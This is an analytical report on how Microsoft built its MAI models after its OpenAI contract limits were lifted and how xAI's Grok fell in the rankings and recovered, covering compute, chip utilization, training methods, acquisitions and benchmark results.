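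Computing power alone probably does not explain the recovery. Meta made its largest jump, from Llama 4 to Muse Spark, with a model it had deliberately kept small. It used its gigawatt data center for the much larger Muse Wonder models, which came close to first place for two weeks and then fell behind again on harder tests.

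## Microsoft's in-house models, 2024 to December 2026

Microsoft had the money to train a frontier model long before it tried, but its contract with OpenAI did not allow it. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. In October 2025, the two companies lifted most of the contract's limits on what Microsoft could develop itself. Seven months later, Microsoft introduced its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which roughly matched four-month-old Claude models in Microsoft's tests.

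### The limits in the OpenAI contract

Microsoft's old deal with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. The deal also capped the training compute of any model Microsoft built, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. The size of the cap is not public. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

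Under a clause in its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison traces the clause's history. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could earn its early investors the maximum profits due to them, about $100 billion.

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on October 28, 2025, as part of its conversion into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A compute limit remained only for AGI work that used OpenAI's technology, and the companies set it well above the largest training runs of the day.

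Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including the models' parameters and design, until 2032. It kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies changed the deal again in April 2026. The Decoder reports that they dropped the AGI clause, made Microsoft's license non-exclusive and allowed OpenAI to sell through any cloud company.

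Meta's recruits from OpenAI could not lawfully take documents with them. Microsoft had a contractual right to many of the same secrets.

### The Inflection hiring and MAI-1-preview

Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 from Inflection, a startup that made a chatbot called Pi. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees came with him, including Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist. Reuters reported that Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, largely for a license to its models. The UK's competition regulator treated the arrangement as a merger because the team and its know-how had moved to Microsoft together, but cleared it that September.

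The team had experience building models close to the frontier. Inflection said its last model before the move nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. The team also moved as a group, and in Groysberg's study, moving as a group protected stock analysts from a drop in performance.

The Information reported in May 2024 that Microsoft was training MAI-1, a model with about 500 billion parameters. Microsoft did not offer a public test version, MAI-1-preview, until August 2025, 15 months later. It had trained this mixture-of-experts model on about 15,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization could perform 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. CNBC reported that the model ranked 13th for text on Arena at launch, behind models from six other developers.

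xAI had matched GPT-4 within 13 months of its founding, on about 8,000 chips. Microsoft AI needed 17 months to reach 13th place. The compute cap is one possible reason. Suleyman's group also ran consumer products, including Copilot and the Bing search engine, so building models was only part of its job. And there was little hurry. In April 2025 Suleyman told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was to be "a very tight second", because a company that waits three to six months can build the same thing more cheaply.

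### The superintelligence team

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on November 6, 2025, nine days after the new contract. The team included researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Suleyman would not tell Goldman and Kahn how many chips the team had. He expected self-sufficiency to take several years.

In April 2026 the team released models that transcribe speech, generate voices and make images. Suleyman said at the time that frontier language models were a year or two away.

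Microsoft kept hiring. By August, Ali Farhadi led the team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). Farhadi had run the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the data and code behind its language models, and Microsoft also recruited several of his former colleagues. The institute's methods were already public, so Microsoft mainly gained the skill of the people it hired.

### MAI-Thinking-1: size and compute

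Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1 on June 2, 2026, along with six other models. Its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. Microsoft trained the base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 3.55 trillion in mid-training, which emphasized science, mathematics and code.

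This took 6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion, or 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, by the six-operations rule. That is about twice the compute used for Reflection's Beam, a fifth of that used for Llama 3.1 405B and a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Grok 3 used more than 60 times as much.

Microsoft used 8,192 GB200s, which are newer and much faster Nvidia chips than the H100. Utilization was low, at about 20%, but each chip still did about 500 trillion useful operations a second, compared with the 390 trillion Meta reported for Behemoth on H100s. At that speed, the whole run would take about three weeks.

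Part of the loss was deliberate. Microsoft's training software produces a bit-for-bit identical model whenever engineers repeat a run on the same hardware. This slows the chips but makes faults much easier to trace.

Microsoft also had to do engineering work that money alone does not buy. When it doubled its cluster from 4,096 to 8,192 chips and adopted a design with more and smaller experts, utilization fell from 22% to 16%. Engineers raised it to 20% by speeding up the attention software and reducing the time spent waiting on CPUs. Utilization fell two points when they next enlarged the model, and they recovered that loss too. They made more than 20 such improvements across these generations.

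### Testing design choices at small scale

Microsoft built its process around the separate tests of design choices that, according to SemiAnalysis, Meta had skipped for Llama 4. It trained each proposed design at several sizes, starting with a model of 365 million active parameters, and fitted a curve to the results of its current design:

loss = A × compute^(−α) + E

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, E is the part that no amount of compute removes, and A and α describe how fast the rest shrinks. Microsoft used this curve to calculate an efficiency gain for the new design:

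efficiency gain = compute the current design would need / compute the new design used

A gain of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more compute to match the new one. Microsoft repeated the comparison at different sizes because many improvements fade as models grow.

MAI-Base-1 has experts in every second layer. Microsoft also tested a design with experts in every layer and one expert shared by all tokens. Relative to the alternating layout, that design scored 1.03 on efficiency when Microsoft counted arithmetic, but only 0.82 when it counted training time, because the chips ran it less efficiently. Microsoft kept the alternating layout, which reached the same quality in 18% less time. Another developer with different software might have reached the opposite conclusion, so copying the published design would not necessarily bring the same benefit.

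The efficiency gain from the first version trained on GB200s to the final one was 1.69. The report compares the finished base model with open-weight rivals on text that Microsoft had kept out of its training data. The scores are in bits per byte, the amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions, so lower is better.

| Base model | Active / total parameters | Code | Science and engineering | Mathematics |
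|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 billion / 685 billion | 0.2505 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
| Microsoft's previous model | 23 billion / 612 billion | 0.2483 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion / 1 trillion | 0.2478 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 0.2441 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 0.2401 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |

MAI-Base-1 beat models of about its own size and lost to the larger DeepSeek-V4 Pro on every test. Microsoft chose the tests, and the test code came from its own training software, which may resemble other Microsoft code the model had seen. The comparison is still useful because it isolates pretraining, where the results put Microsoft near the best Chinese open-weight developers. The tests cannot compare Microsoft with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models do not give outsiders the necessary probabilities.

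### Data and distillation

Microsoft says it used no other company's model as a teacher. It gathered web pages, PDFs, books, journals and public code itself, tried to remove text written by AI, and excluded Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. It used no synthetic text in pretraining.

This was a change for Microsoft, whose research division had trained Phi-4-reasoning, a small model released in 2025, on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. In explaining its approach to MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft argues that a model trained by imitation depends on its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to avoid imitation, because business customers want to know where a model's abilities came from.

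Microsoft still used other companies' work in small ways. It used OpenAI's published tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, although its own tokenizers had done somewhat better in tests. It used a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba to find documents with nearly the same meaning, and it had language models choose which passages of some web pages to keep. None of this trained MAI-Thinking-1 on another model's answers, so the claim about distillation is correct if Microsoft's account of its method is accurate.

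In the launch speech, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI called its data "commercially licenced", but the technical report describes a mixture of licensed material and publicly available text, much of it from ordinary web pages.

### Learning to reason without a teacher

Microsoft began reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on examples of good reasoning, which a developer can get by distilling another model. The company used a version of GRPO, a method that DeepSeek had published in 2024, and took its first instructions to the model from a DeepSeek paper.

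In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and the software compares each answer's reward with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the others earn 0. The correct answers have an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the problem provides no training signal. Microsoft therefore discarded problems that were far too easy or too hard for the model at that point.

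Like Meta, Microsoft subtracted a penalty for long answers, but it made the penalty depend on difficulty:

length penalty ∝ share of attempts that succeed × answer length / maximum length

For answers of the same length, the length penalty is nine times as large on a problem the model solves 90% of the time as on one it solves 10% of the time. The model therefore learns to be brief on easy problems and can still think at length about hard ones. Microsoft also raised the maximum length in steps, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, to avoid using compute on long answers before the model could benefit from them.

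The early runs often collapsed. Small numerical differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model on them built up until the model's performance suddenly dropped. To recover the lost progress, Microsoft fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on answers from the failed run and restarted from there. It calls this self-distillation, since the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. Collapses became rarer as engineers improved the software. Microsoft trained three specialist models this way, for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them into MAI-Thinking-1.

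### Comparisons with Claude

Microsoft reported that MAI Thinking 1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult test of repairing and extending software. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) calls the SWE-Bench Pro result "toe-to-toe" with Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft took the other developers' scores from their own documentation, so the test conditions may have differed.

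SWE-Bench Pro scores are also weaker evidence of general ability than the comparison with Opus suggests. On the same day, Microsoft introduced MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model that it said had 5 billion parameters. That model scored 51%, within two points of MAI-Thinking-1, so matching Opus 4.6 on this test does not show that either Microsoft model equals Opus in other work.

In the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, professional raters from Surge, a data company, judged answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model had written them, and preferred MAI-Thinking-1 overall. Microsoft helped design the evaluation. Another Microsoft product page describes the two models as "at parity" and gives an AIME score of 95.9%. The difference in AIME scores may reflect another version or test run, but the two descriptions of the human ratings suggest that any lead over Sonnet was small.

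Anthropic had released both Claude models in February. If Microsoft's results are accurate, it trailed Anthropic by about four months on the tests it selected. Businesses had to wait longer, because Microsoft did not open the public preview of MAI-Thinking-1 until August 12.

### MAI-Base-2 and the November models

Microsoft AI (2026) announced MAI-Base-2 on October 15, 2026, a much larger base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. Pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 GB200s, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. If utilization was again 20%, it used about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times as many as MAI-Base-1 and somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

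Suleyman told employees the same day that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter of the compute. Business Insider obtained his remarks, and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) summarizes them. He said the comparison relied on technical information that Microsoft held about OpenAI's models, so outsiders could not check it.

Suleyman was more careful in public. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers report how well their models predict a common set of texts, and agree on levels they would not go beyond until safety monitoring had caught up. Suleyman replied that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, where lower is better, which put it "in the same ballpark" as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives OpenAI's results as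 about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models.

The score is a log-perplexity, so lower is better. If OpenAI calculates it per token using natural logarithms, 0.819 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 44%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and at least 45% for the newest models. On that scale, Microsoft had covered most of the distance from GPT-4 to the frontier of pretraining.

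MAI-Base-2 still needed post-training. When Microsoft released seven more models on November 17, MAI-Thinking-1 was still the only reasoning model on its website. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises the new coding model, MAI Code 2, mainly on price. The company says the model reaches 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's performance for 5% of the price, and 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) warns of a "cliff" in the model's results on another coding benchmark, SWE-Atlas.

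Microsoft had no general model among the top six when version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out in late October.

### Seven months after the limits

The outside restriction on Microsoft ended suddenly, at a time that depended on OpenAI's need for a new corporate structure and not on whether Microsoft's models were succeeding, which makes this close to a natural experiment. But Microsoft had wanted the change and prepared for it. Suleyman said in November 2025 that his division had been working toward self-sufficiency for about a year, and the first prototypes of MAI-Base-1 ran on H100s, before the team had GB200s. Seven months is therefore too short an estimate of how long a rich company needs to build a competitive model from scratch. The 26 months from the Inflection hiring to MAI-Thinking-1 are probably too long an estimate, because Microsoft was not allowed to try in earnest for most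 of that time.

The compute cap may have held Microsoft back less than its lack of a tested design, cleaned data and a stable method for reinforcement learning. Its engineers needed several generations of models to develop these. At 20% utilization, the 15,000 H100s behind MAI-1-preview could have completed MAI-Base-1's training in about four weeks. If the contract's secret cap was anywhere near GPT-4's level, it would have permitted that run. Some of the books and journals in the training data date from March 2026, so Microsoft finished the base model no more than three months before launch.

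Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI also made an in-house frontier model less urgent. The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* describes Microsoft as the most prominent buyer of other companies' AI for most of the period since ChatGPT. Microsoft could sell GPT models to its cloud customers on the day OpenAI released them, and as a large shareholder it gained when OpenAI did well. Amazon faced much the same choice because of its similar partnership with Anthropic. For Microsoft, a cheaper model for a narrow job was worth more than a second-best general one. At the June launch, Microsoft said a version of its model tuned for Excel was comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times as efficient, although the efficiency figure was a projection from list prices.

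It is harder to establish how much know-how came from OpenAI. The methods in the technical report come mostly from public work by DeepSeek, Google and others, but OpenAI may still have helped, since Microsoft would be unlikely to publish its partner's secrets. Microsoft's rights also did not guarantee that it would get the knowledge. The Information reported in 2025 that Suleyman had clashed with OpenAI's staff the year before because they had not given Microsoft documentation on how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, worked.

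The clearest benefit, which Suleyman described to his employees in October, was that Microsoft could compare MAI-Base-2 directly with OpenAI's unpublished base models and knew how much compute OpenAI had used to train them. Microsoft could therefore measure how far behind it was in pretraining before deciding whether to pay for a longer run, while Meta and xAI had to estimate their own gaps from finished products.

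## Grok's decline and recovery, August 2025 to December 2026

xAI led the Intelligence Index in July 2025, had dropped to 17th place by May 2026, and drew level with OpenAI that August. Between those dates most of its founders left and SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX then rented xAI's first large cluster to Anthropic and agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which makes AI coding software. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test inside a single developer, although several of the changes overlapped.

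### From first place to seventeenth

OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5 a month after Grok 4 came out. xAI's next model, Grok 4.1, did best with ordinary users. Released on November 17, 2025, it topped Arena's ranking with a score of 1,483, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it a day later with 1,501. Grok 4.20 followed as a test version in February 2026. In March, xAI's best model was still only eight points behind Anthropic's on Arena.

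Grok 4.3 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in April, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been third at the start of that month. But *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, puts Grok 4.3 17th in May. New models from rivals probably account for some of the drop. Such rankings can include several models from one developer, so 17th place does not mean 16 companies were ahead.

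Even the score of 53 overstated the model's ability. When Artificial Analysis shifted the index toward agentic work in June, GPT-5.4 lost 6 points, Meta's Muse Spark lost 9 and Grok 4.3 lost about 15. xAI's model was weakest at long tasks that require software tools, the kind of work missing from Grok 4's benchmark list a year earlier.

xAI had also made its model much smaller. In November 2025 Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) describes as double the size of the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. Those two would then have had about 3 trillion. By May 2026 Grok was running on X with a model called v8-small, which had 0.5 trillion, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). A model a sixth of the size costs less to run but usually holds fewer facts. The comparison is rough, because xAI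 has not disclosed how many of these parameters are active for each token.

### The founders leave and SpaceX takes over

Nine of xAI's 11 co-founders other than Musk had left by mid-March 2026, according to Futurism's *Starting Over*, and Fortune (2026) gives the same total. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, Christian Szegedy left the month Grok 3 was released, and Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025, a month after Grok 4's release. The others left in quick succession. *Starting Over* reports that six of the nine had resigned by mid-February 2026. Guodong Zhang, who led the company's image generation product, was one of the last to leave.

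The nine xAI had lost included Szegedy, Greg Yang and Jimmy Ba, who helped invent batch normalization, μTransfer and Adam, respectively. xAI could still use these methods because they are public. The larger loss was probably the researchers' judgment about which experiments to run and which early results to trust.

SpaceX bought xAI in February, in the middle of these departures. Musk said the purpose was to build data centers in orbit, which he expects to be the cheapest source of computing power for AI. That goal had little to do with Grok's quality, but the merger gave xAI a far richer owner that could pay for acquisitions with its own shares.

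At a companywide meeting in February, Musk described layoffs and a new structure of four teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions*. On March 12 he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as he had once done at Tesla. Futurism's *Back to One* quotes him telling a conference that week that "Grok is currently behind in coding". It also cites a Financial Times report that employees thought Grok's training data was inadequate and had left it far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools.

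Musk's admissions are fairly credible because he made them a few months before SpaceX's stock market listing, when he had good reason to praise xAI. But they also let him blame people who had left.

xAI fell behind before most of its founders left, which suggests that their departures did not cause the decline. Eight of the 11 were still there when GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 and when xAI released Grok 4.1. Six left in early 2026, shortly before Grok 4.3, some perhaps because they could already see the company slipping. Their absence may have made Grok 4.3 worse, but a model with 0.5 trillion parameters would probably have struggled against the leaders anyway.

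### The 11% report

In the spring of 2026 xAI also gained a reputation for wasting its chips. The accounts stem from a single internal memo, which Business Insider reported on first. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* then cited a person who had seen the memo's data. xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia chips, and its model FLOP utilization had been around 11% in the preceding weeks. A researcher at a rival company said most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40%, but considered 11% appallingly low.

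The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gave figures of 43 to 46% for Meta and Google and calculated that xAI was using the equivalent of about 60,000 chips. Its headline could easily make readers think nine in ten chips were switched off. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* applied the 11% to Colossus 1 alone, which has fewer than half the chips in The Information's account. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* was more careful, saying it was unclear how much of the figure came from low demand and how much from low utilization.

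Strictly, utilization describes chips that are working on a training run. If the memo averaged over the whole fleet, as the figure of 500,000 chips suggests, it combined two quantities:

fleet average = share of chip time in use × utilization while in use

An average of 11% could then mean that every chip was working at 11%, that half were working at 22%, or that slightly more than a quarter were working at 40%. The first would mean that xAI's training software was very inefficient, and the last that its software was as good as its rivals' but the company had too little work for its chips. The Information's explanation suggests a mixture, since it describes researchers who use chips in bursts and need fewer while they study the results.

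The comparison with 40% may also be unfair. Ceramic, an AI infrastructure startup, puts typical utilization at 40%, but at 20% for mixture-of-experts models trained in FP8, a less precise number format that doubles a chip's theoretical speed. If xAI measured its 11% against that doubled speed, the usual method would give 22%, about what Meta achieved for Llama 4 Scout. Microsoft reached only about 20% for MAI-Base-1. Any company's average will also be low if its chips spend much of their time on reinforcement learning or answering customers, because generating text uses chips less fully than pretraining does.

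Mixed hardware is a weaker explanation, though Tom's Hardware treats it as central. The article cites a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, that puts about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s in Colossus 1. In a training run that uses all of them, the faster chips finish each step early and wait for the slower ones. But the H100 and H200 have the same rated speed and differ mainly in memory, so only the GB200s would have to wait. Microsoft's figures imply that a GB200 is rated at about 2,500 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100. If every GB200 slowed to the speed of an H100, the cluster would lose about 12% of its capacity. That would reduce a utilization of 40% to 35%, still more than three times 11%.

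Colossus 1 could not have been the whole problem either. Even if it had delivered nothing while xAI's other 280,000 chips ran at 40%, the fleet would still have averaged 22%. The newer chips in Colossus 2, xAI's second site, must also have been underused, perhaps because engineers were still bringing them into service.

### How much compute xAI still had

At 11% utilization, xAI's 500,000 chips did as much useful work as 137,500 chips at 40%, or a little over a quarter of what a well-run fleet of 500,000 could provide. If all 500,000 were H100s, they would deliver 4.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, compared with 1.5 × 10²⁷ at 40%.

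Even so, the fleet could have repeated Grok 3's training run, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about every 98 days, or sooner because many of the chips were newer and faster than the H100. Part of the fleet had to serve customers, but a shortage of compute cannot easily explain why xAI was offering a model a sixth the size of Grok 4. The memo is better evidence of poor software or poor planning.

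The 11% utilization figure also casts some doubt on the figures for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 11% utilization, that many hours would yield only 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the estimate. Either xAI used its chips much better in 2025, before the fleet grew and the founders left, or Grok 4 took far less compute than estimated.

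### Renting Colossus to competitors

In February 2026 Musk publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic". In May SpaceX leased it all of Colossus 1, which gave Anthropic more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage had been growing at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter.

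Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told Axios that Colossus 1 had more capacity than Grok's users ever needed. Anthropic wanted the chips mainly to answer customers' requests. The mix of chips matters little for that work because each request runs on only a small group of them, and the groups do not have to stay synchronized.

Mirae estimated that the Colossus 1 lease could bring SpaceX $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 per chip-hour. xAI was losing about $6 billion a year at the time. The lease terms were not public, so Mirae based its estimate on typical rental prices.

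SpaceX later leased capacity to Google and Reflection, the developer of Beam, and extended its business with Anthropic. 新智元, citing a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing, reports that the Anthropic agreements involve about 325,000 Nvidia chips and that Colossus 2 is now used both to serve Anthropic and to train Grok 5.

xAI gave up about 44% of its chips when it leased out Colossus 1 in May 2026, yet its best results in a year came in the following three months. It kept its best hardware, which was at Colossus 2. Work on that site had started in March 2025, and by August 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers there, enough to cool roughly 110,000 GB200s. At their rated speed, that many GB200s would equal about 280,000 H100s, slightly more than all of Colossus 1. According to Mirae, xAI had moved its main training work to Colossus 2 before the lease.

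### Cursor and its data

Software developers use Cursor to write and edit code with AI models. Musk hired two of Cursor's senior employees in March 2026. In June SpaceX announced that it would buy the company for $60 billion in SpaceX shares, more than four times what Meta had paid for its stake in Scale AI. SpaceX could pay in shares because investors were about to value it at more than $1 trillion.

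SpaceX gained a popular product and its staff, but the most unusual part of the purchase for training Grok was the data. 刘 reports that Cursor supplied trillions of tokens from real software development. The data covers many codebases and records how developers changed the code, which tools they used and how they worked with AI agents.

Public code on the web mostly lacks this record of the work. A finished program does not show that its author first edited the wrong file, ran a test, read the error message and went back. A model trained on such sequences can learn how to proceed after a failure, which it must do repeatedly during a long task.

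Many of the agents in Cursor run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the records probably contain a lot of text that those models wrote. If SpaceX trained Grok on that text, some of the benefit came from distilling the leading models, whose outputs Cursor's users had in effect collected for SpaceX.

Musk said Cursor's data was added in "supplemental training", a stage after the main pretraining run. The base model, V9, has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as v8-small. Musk disclosed V9 in late May, when its training was complete. On June 28 he announced that Grok 4.5, built from V9 and the Cursor data, was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla.

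### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

Grok 4.5 came out on July 8. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) scored it 16 points above Grok 4.3 and ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It was ahead of every Google model and every open-weight model.

Coding had been Grok's acknowledged weakness. On a separate index for coding agents, Grok 4.5 scored 76 in Grok Build, the company's own coding program, on par with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and just below Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. It used an average of 1.9 million tokens per task at a cost of $2.49, compared with 6.2 million tokens and $5.07 for GPT-5.5, and 7.2 million tokens and $11.80 for Fable 5.

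Grok 4.5 also answered 52% of questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, rose from 25% to 54%. As a result, wrong answers rose from about 16% of all questions to about 26%. Artificial Analysis notes that this pattern is common in larger models.

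xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12 and scored 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, at 63 and 62. Its gains were largest in agentic work. In Artificial Analysis' tests, it answered 50.7% of the tasks correctly in a simulated bank's customer service department, where Grok 4.5 had managed 33%. Its score for office work on GDPval-AA rose from 1,543 to 1,753. If those points work like chess ratings, graders would prefer Grok 4.6's work to Grok 4.5's about 77% of the time.

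The newer model also used fewer turns and input tokens on long projects than Claude Opus 5, although Opus 5 produced better work. It averaged about 53 turns and half a billion input tokens per project, compared with 103 turns and two billion tokens for Opus 5.

SpaceXAI seems to have made these gains without a larger base model. It improved the training recipe and extended the supplemental training, adding engineering data and model-written text on reasoning and advanced technical subjects. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) adds that the company used Grok 4.5 to help optimize fine-tuning, with an emphasis on science and programming, before a further stage of reinforcement learning.

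However, John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he "wouldn't say" SpaceXAI had "caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic".

### What caused the recovery

xAI had much of what it needed for Grok 4.5 before SpaceX announced the Cursor purchase. It had moved its training to Colossus 2, Musk had reorganized the staff and hired the first two people from Cursor, and the V9 base model was finished. Only the Cursor data and the later stages of training remained.

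The larger base model probably explains most of the gain in factual knowledge, since records of people writing code contain few answers to general questions. It must have helped with coding too. But V9 was still only about half the size of the base behind Grok 4, so xAI was partly reversing its earlier move to a smaller model, which does not require new know-how.

Cursor's data is the likeliest reason that the gains were so strong in coding and agentic work. In March employees had blamed Grok's training data for its weakness in coding, and four months later Grok was level with GPT-5.5 on the index for coding agents. There is no version of Grok 4.5 without the Cursor data to compare it with, however, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the 16 points it contributed. Grok 4.6 provides some indirect support. It gained another five to seven points in five weeks from more training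 and better data, apparently on the same base. (Artificial Analysis measured the gain as five points, although Grok 4.5 had scored 54 at its launch.)

It is hard to tell how much Cursor's staff contributed to Grok 4.5 and how much its data did, because the people who had built the product would know which of its records were useful and how to clean them. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes the model as the first the company trained with Cursor, and Artificial Analysis congratulated both companies on the release. Most of Cursor's staff can't have had long to influence the model as SpaceX employees, since the company announced the purchase in June and was testing Grok 4.5 by the end of that month. In August, Axios was still describing the deal as an agreement to buy Cursor.

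SpaceX might therefore have gained much of the early benefit for far less than $60 billion by licensing the data and working with Cursor on a joint project. Owning Cursor lets it keep the data from competitors, collect more every day and sell Grok to Cursor's customers.

The better cluster probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. Based on the calculation for Colossus 1, uniform chips would have sped up a training run by about 14% at most. Engineers may have gained more by tuning their software for one generation of hardware, but no later utilization figure is public.

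The most ambitious part of the reorganization came too late to help Grok catch up with OpenAI. Musk says his engineers spent six to eight months rewriting, in C and C++, the software for training, reinforcement learning and running models. Engineers who had worked on software for Starlink and Starship took part. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) identifies Grok 4.8 as a model trained with the new software, and SpaceXAI had not yet released that model when Grok 4.6 drew level. The new team structure may have helped, but outsiders could not measure how much.

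The recovery is good evidence that xAI could do without its founders. At least nine of the 11 had left, and five months later the company was again within about two months of the leaders. It still had their code, the engineers they had trained and a large body of published methods. The founders may also have made some of the design decisions for the base model. xAI was training seven models on Colossus 2 by April 8, weeks after the last of the nine departures, and developers choose a model's design well before training begins. A model designed entirely after March would be a stronger test.

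### Grok 4.7 and the wait for Grok 5

Musk predicted in August that the next release would "exceed all current models". On September 14, a week before it came out, he lowered that prediction, saying the model would roughly equal Claude Opus 5 and that its image and other multimodal abilities still needed fixing. He did not expect to match GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable models until Grok 4.9.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a new, larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run, with more tasks that take many hours to complete. The company's comparison includes these results.

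| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long terminal tasks) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
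| HealthBench Professional | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 improved on its predecessor in every row and was strong in engineering and law. But the company mostly compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had already introduced GPT-6 Astra. CursorBench also comes from a company that SpaceX was buying. Fable 5.1 remained 20 points ahead of Grok 4.7 on the long terminal tasks. By late October, Artificial Analysis had measured the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

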